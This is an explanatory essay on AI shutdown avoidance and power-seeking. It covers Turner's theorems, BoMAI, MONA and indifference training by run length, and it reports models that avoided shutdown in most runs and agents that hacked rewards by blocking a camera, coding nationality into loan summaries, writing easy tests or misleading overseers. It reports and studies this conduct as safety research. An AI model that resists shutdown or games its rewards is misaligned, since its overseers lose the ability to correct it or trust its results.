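Suppose an agent can take an outcome worth U at every step, starting now. It can instead spend one step without reward to reach a junction, where it picks one of three other outcomes and keeps it forever. Let M be the largest per-step value among those three. If the agent discounts geometrically with factor γ, the first option is worth U/(1 − γ) and the junction is worth γM/(1 − γ), so the agent should go to the junction if γM is greater than U.

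If we don't know what the agent's goal will be, we can draw all four values independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. For a given M, the chance that U is below γM is γM. Since M averages ¾, going to the junction is better for 3γ/4 of the possible reward functions, which is a majority only if γ is above ⅔. An agent with n steps to live and no discounting compares nU with (n − 1)M, so going to the junction is better for 3(n − 1)/(4n) of the reward functions, which is a majority only if n is at least 4.

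| Steps left, without discounting | γ, with an endless life | Share of reward functions that favour the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 67.5% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 74% |

The share of reward functions that favour the junction depends only on how much of the remaining discount weight the agent gives up by waiting. Under geometric discounting, a longer detour requires a higher γ for that share to be a majority. With γ = 0.99, most reward functions favour the junction if the detour takes up to 40 steps. Under average reward, the share is ¾ however long the detour takes. More outcomes at the junction also raise the share, but if γ is ½ or less, no number of them produces a majority.

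We can treat being switched off as the single outcome and staying on as the way to the junction. This assumes that the reward for being off is as uncertain as any other. If being off always gives 0, as death does for AIXI, whether the agent prefers to stay on depends on the sign of the other rewards. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes shutdown-seeking agents as fairly safe but not very useful.

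### Theorems about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind for finite MDPs without assuming a uniform distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. An action "tends to" be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative is.

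For example, suppose the four outcomes are worth 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the junction always gives 0 (although the theorems reassign its reward too). There are 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes. In 18 of them, the 0.9 lies beyond the junction, so an agent that maximises average reward should go to the junction. An agent with γ = 0.3 should go there in only 6, because the delay reduces the 0.9 to 0.27. That is worth waiting for only if the outcome available without the junction is worth 0.1.

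Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent can achieve from there. They leave out the reward of the state itself and rescale this average so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½, and the junction has a power of ¾ whatever γ is. Going to the junction therefore counts as seeking power even for a short-sighted agent, but when γ is below ⅔, it isn't optimal for most reward functions.

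One theorem by Turner and colleagues holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but it requires a strict symmetry, which they describe as hard to satisfy. The futures possible after one action must include a copy of those possible after the other, with the same timing and only the states swapped. If the agent also can't reach these states any other way, the action with more possible futures tends to be optimal. Our example lacks this symmetry because only the junction involves a wait. If the agent also had to wait a step for the single outcome, the junction would be better for ¾ of reward functions at every γ above 0.

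Their other main theorem needs less symmetry but applies only to average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. Delays no longer matter, so it is enough to compare the situations in which the agent can settle permanently. If there are at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reassignments of reward make it better to end up somewhere else. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so the best policy usually avoids entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including functions unrelated to the game's normal score.

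For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources. But Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise average reward, so the result about shutdown holds for reward functions without ties once γ is close enough to 1. The average-reward theorem gives no guarantee for an agent with a short horizon.

Going to the state with more power can also be a detour. Suppose an agent can go straight to a fork with two final outcomes, or go first to a third outcome, where it can either stay or move on to the fork. When γ is near 1 and rewards are uniformly distributed, the third outcome has a power of ¾ and the fork has ⅔. But an agent that knows its reward function should go to the third outcome only if that is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that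 being optimal doesn't by definition mean seeking power.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

A real agent has one set of goals, and its designers try to choose them well. If they manage to give the highest reward to shutting down on request, it doesn't matter that most reassignments of the rewards would favour staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls this problem "motivational inertness", meaning that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values. It also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

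Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random, but they suspect it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They also stress that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents usually can't observe the full state of their environment. They write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Later work weakens some of the assumptions. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), researchers have extended the theorems to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own. The extension to learned goals, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), also works by swapping rewards. If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than certain states that the agent could reach and revisit.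 Swapping its reward with that of one of those states makes staying on better. Which states qualify depends on γ. Counting the goals an agent could have still can't show which one training will produce.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that even if an agent does tend to seek power, knowing this may not help much in predicting what it will do, because in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks its options. Knowing it is more useful when the agent has a chance to gain almost absolute power.

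Experiments with language models give mixed evidence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 avoided it in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still avoided it in 72%. Thorstad reports that Google DeepMind researchers, in follow-up work on three leading models, eliminated the resistance by giving clearer instructions.

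These models had a task to finish and little reason to think anyone wanted them to stop, so their behaviour may reflect confusion about instructions more than a drive to survive. The experiment also didn't vary how much weight the models gave to later outcomes, so it doesn't test how the theorems' results depend on γ.

### Short episodes in a sealed room

A long horizon can give an agent an incentive to survive, and one remedy is to shorten the horizon. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and enters rewards. The episode ends before the door opens, so anything the agent causes outside the room happens too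 late to affect that episode's rewards.

BoMAI needs the room as well as the short episode, because an agent with internet access could seize resources and use them to raise its reward within the same episode. Inside the room, BoMAI still has a limited incentive to keep the episode going, because the remaining steps all give a reward of 0 if the operator leaves early. In a 100-step episode with a reward of 1 per step, the agent would lose 40 in reward if the operator left after step 60. It therefore has a reason to persuade the operator to stay, but only until the episode's scheduled end.

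Like Mentee, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions, but it does so for whole episodes at a time. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee requires its initial beliefs to include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

However, BoMAI could learn a wrong model of where its rewards come from. It could model the reward as the number the operator types or as the number the computer stores in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience perfectly. Under the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

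To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that follows events outside the room should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. They prove that, if so, a strong enough penalty on memory brings the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as we like.

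The assumption about memory is crucial, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this did not test models of a room and the world around it. The guarantee also gives no time by which BoMAI becomes safe, and nobody could run the algorithm because it has to simulate the whole world many times.

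BoMAI would also be less useful than an agent that can act in the world. It can only give advice, and its reward depends on whether it convinces the operator, not on whether the advice is correct. Cohen and colleagues think operators could deal with this by trial and error, such as by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its previous proposal. This seems reasonable for mistakes that people can detect and survive. BoMAI gains nothing from harm that its advice causes in the outside world, but it also has no incentive to prevent that harm.

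### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single step. Training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action, as if γ were 0. To keep the agent useful, the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later.

In the junction example, an agent with γ = 0 would always take U. If the overseer adds 0.6 for going to the junction, the agent goes there whenever U is below 0.6. The agent can then keep its options open, but only when the overseer sees a reason to.

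Farquhar and colleagues proved that under this objective, an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. So it has no incentive to avoid being switched off later, unless the overseer rewards it for doing so. Their experiments instead tested whether the objective prevents "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers don't want.

In one experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the summary. In the biased data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which let it infer the nationality from the tone of its own summary. With MONA, it scored about as well as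 a model could without knowing the nationality.

In a second experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a small grid received a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. If this took ten extra steps, the agent would lose 0.1 and gain an extra 1. Agents trained with a one-step horizon didn't learn this trick, but agents with long enough horizons did. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do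 the task at all, so the designer had to find a horizon long enough for the agent to learn the task but too short for it to learn the trick.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original team's released results for a neural-network version. The agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA it never did, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. These results used perfect approval, which Heath then replaced with approval learned from examples. The best run still showed no reward hacking, but the agent completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to hack the reward or to do the task.

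MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as misleading the overseer about the current action. It also fails if approval depends on what happens afterwards. In the loan task, when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy.

Requiring a human to understand the purpose of each action can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

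A more basic difficulty is that an agent trained with a short horizon may still care about the distant future. BoMAI explicitly plans for the current episode, but MONA only determines which behaviour training reinforces. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may have long-term aims from another source, such as a "character" that its developers gave it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a policy that understands its situation and plans with an internal goal different from its training reward. Such a policy could choose whatever the overseer approves during training to serve its own long-term goal. Its rewards would then match those of a truly short-sighted policy, so we couldn't use them to determine which of the two training had produced.

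### Preferences only between futures of equal length

Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed. To avoid this without shortening the horizon, he suggests training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths.

For example, such an agent prefers 10 coins to 9 in a five-step life, and 100 coins to 99 in a ten-step life. But it has no preference between 10 coins in five steps and 100 coins in ten, and it still has none if the shorter life gets an eleventh coin. If it found the two options equally good, the extra coin would make it prefer the shorter life.

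Suppose the agent can pay one coin to make a ten-step life more likely. Paying would leave it with 9 coins instead of 10 if its life is short, and 99 instead of 100 if its life is long. It is worse off at either length and doesn't value the change in probability, so it has no reason to pay. It still has a reason to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls an agent "neutral" if it chooses randomly between different lengths and "useful" if it pursues its goal effectively at each length.

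One training method shrinks an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses the same run length. Suppose an agent does two runs and can choose between two lengths for each. A perfect run of either length earns 1, but the second run's reward is halved if it repeats the first run's length. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5 in total. An agent that can't remember the first run can't deliberately alternate, so it does best by choosing each length half the time, which earns 1.75 on average. In simple grid environments, agents trained this way learned to be both useful and neutral about length.

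In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. They also tested the language models in a new kind of situation, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown would happen. The table gives their reported results.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
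| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over to situations it didn't include. But a fully neutral agent should never give up anything to influence shutdown. If a model had an independent 30% chance of doing so at each opportunity, it would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten opportunities. Always picking the most likely option would prevent most of these cases, but the method relies on the agent choosing at random between lengths.

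Thorstad questions one of Thornley's six assumptions, that the agent cares only about what happens and not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. An agent could instead want to shut down whenever someone asks it to, just as a well-trained dog drops food on command even when it would rather eat. He also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents perform worse.

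The mining robot from earlier, which should work slowly to avoid destruction, illustrates one source of this cost. Working fast earns more in a life of any given length, so a robot with no preference between longer and shorter lives would work fast and earn its owner less in total. The same indifference makes it ignore both accidental destruction and the shutdown button.

The published measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, deep reinforcement learning agents trained with the new reward scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. But the measure compares performance at each length separately, so an agent could get a perfect score while letting avoidable accidents cut its life short. The designer could penalise risky work directly, but would have to work out in advance which risks the robot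 should avoid.
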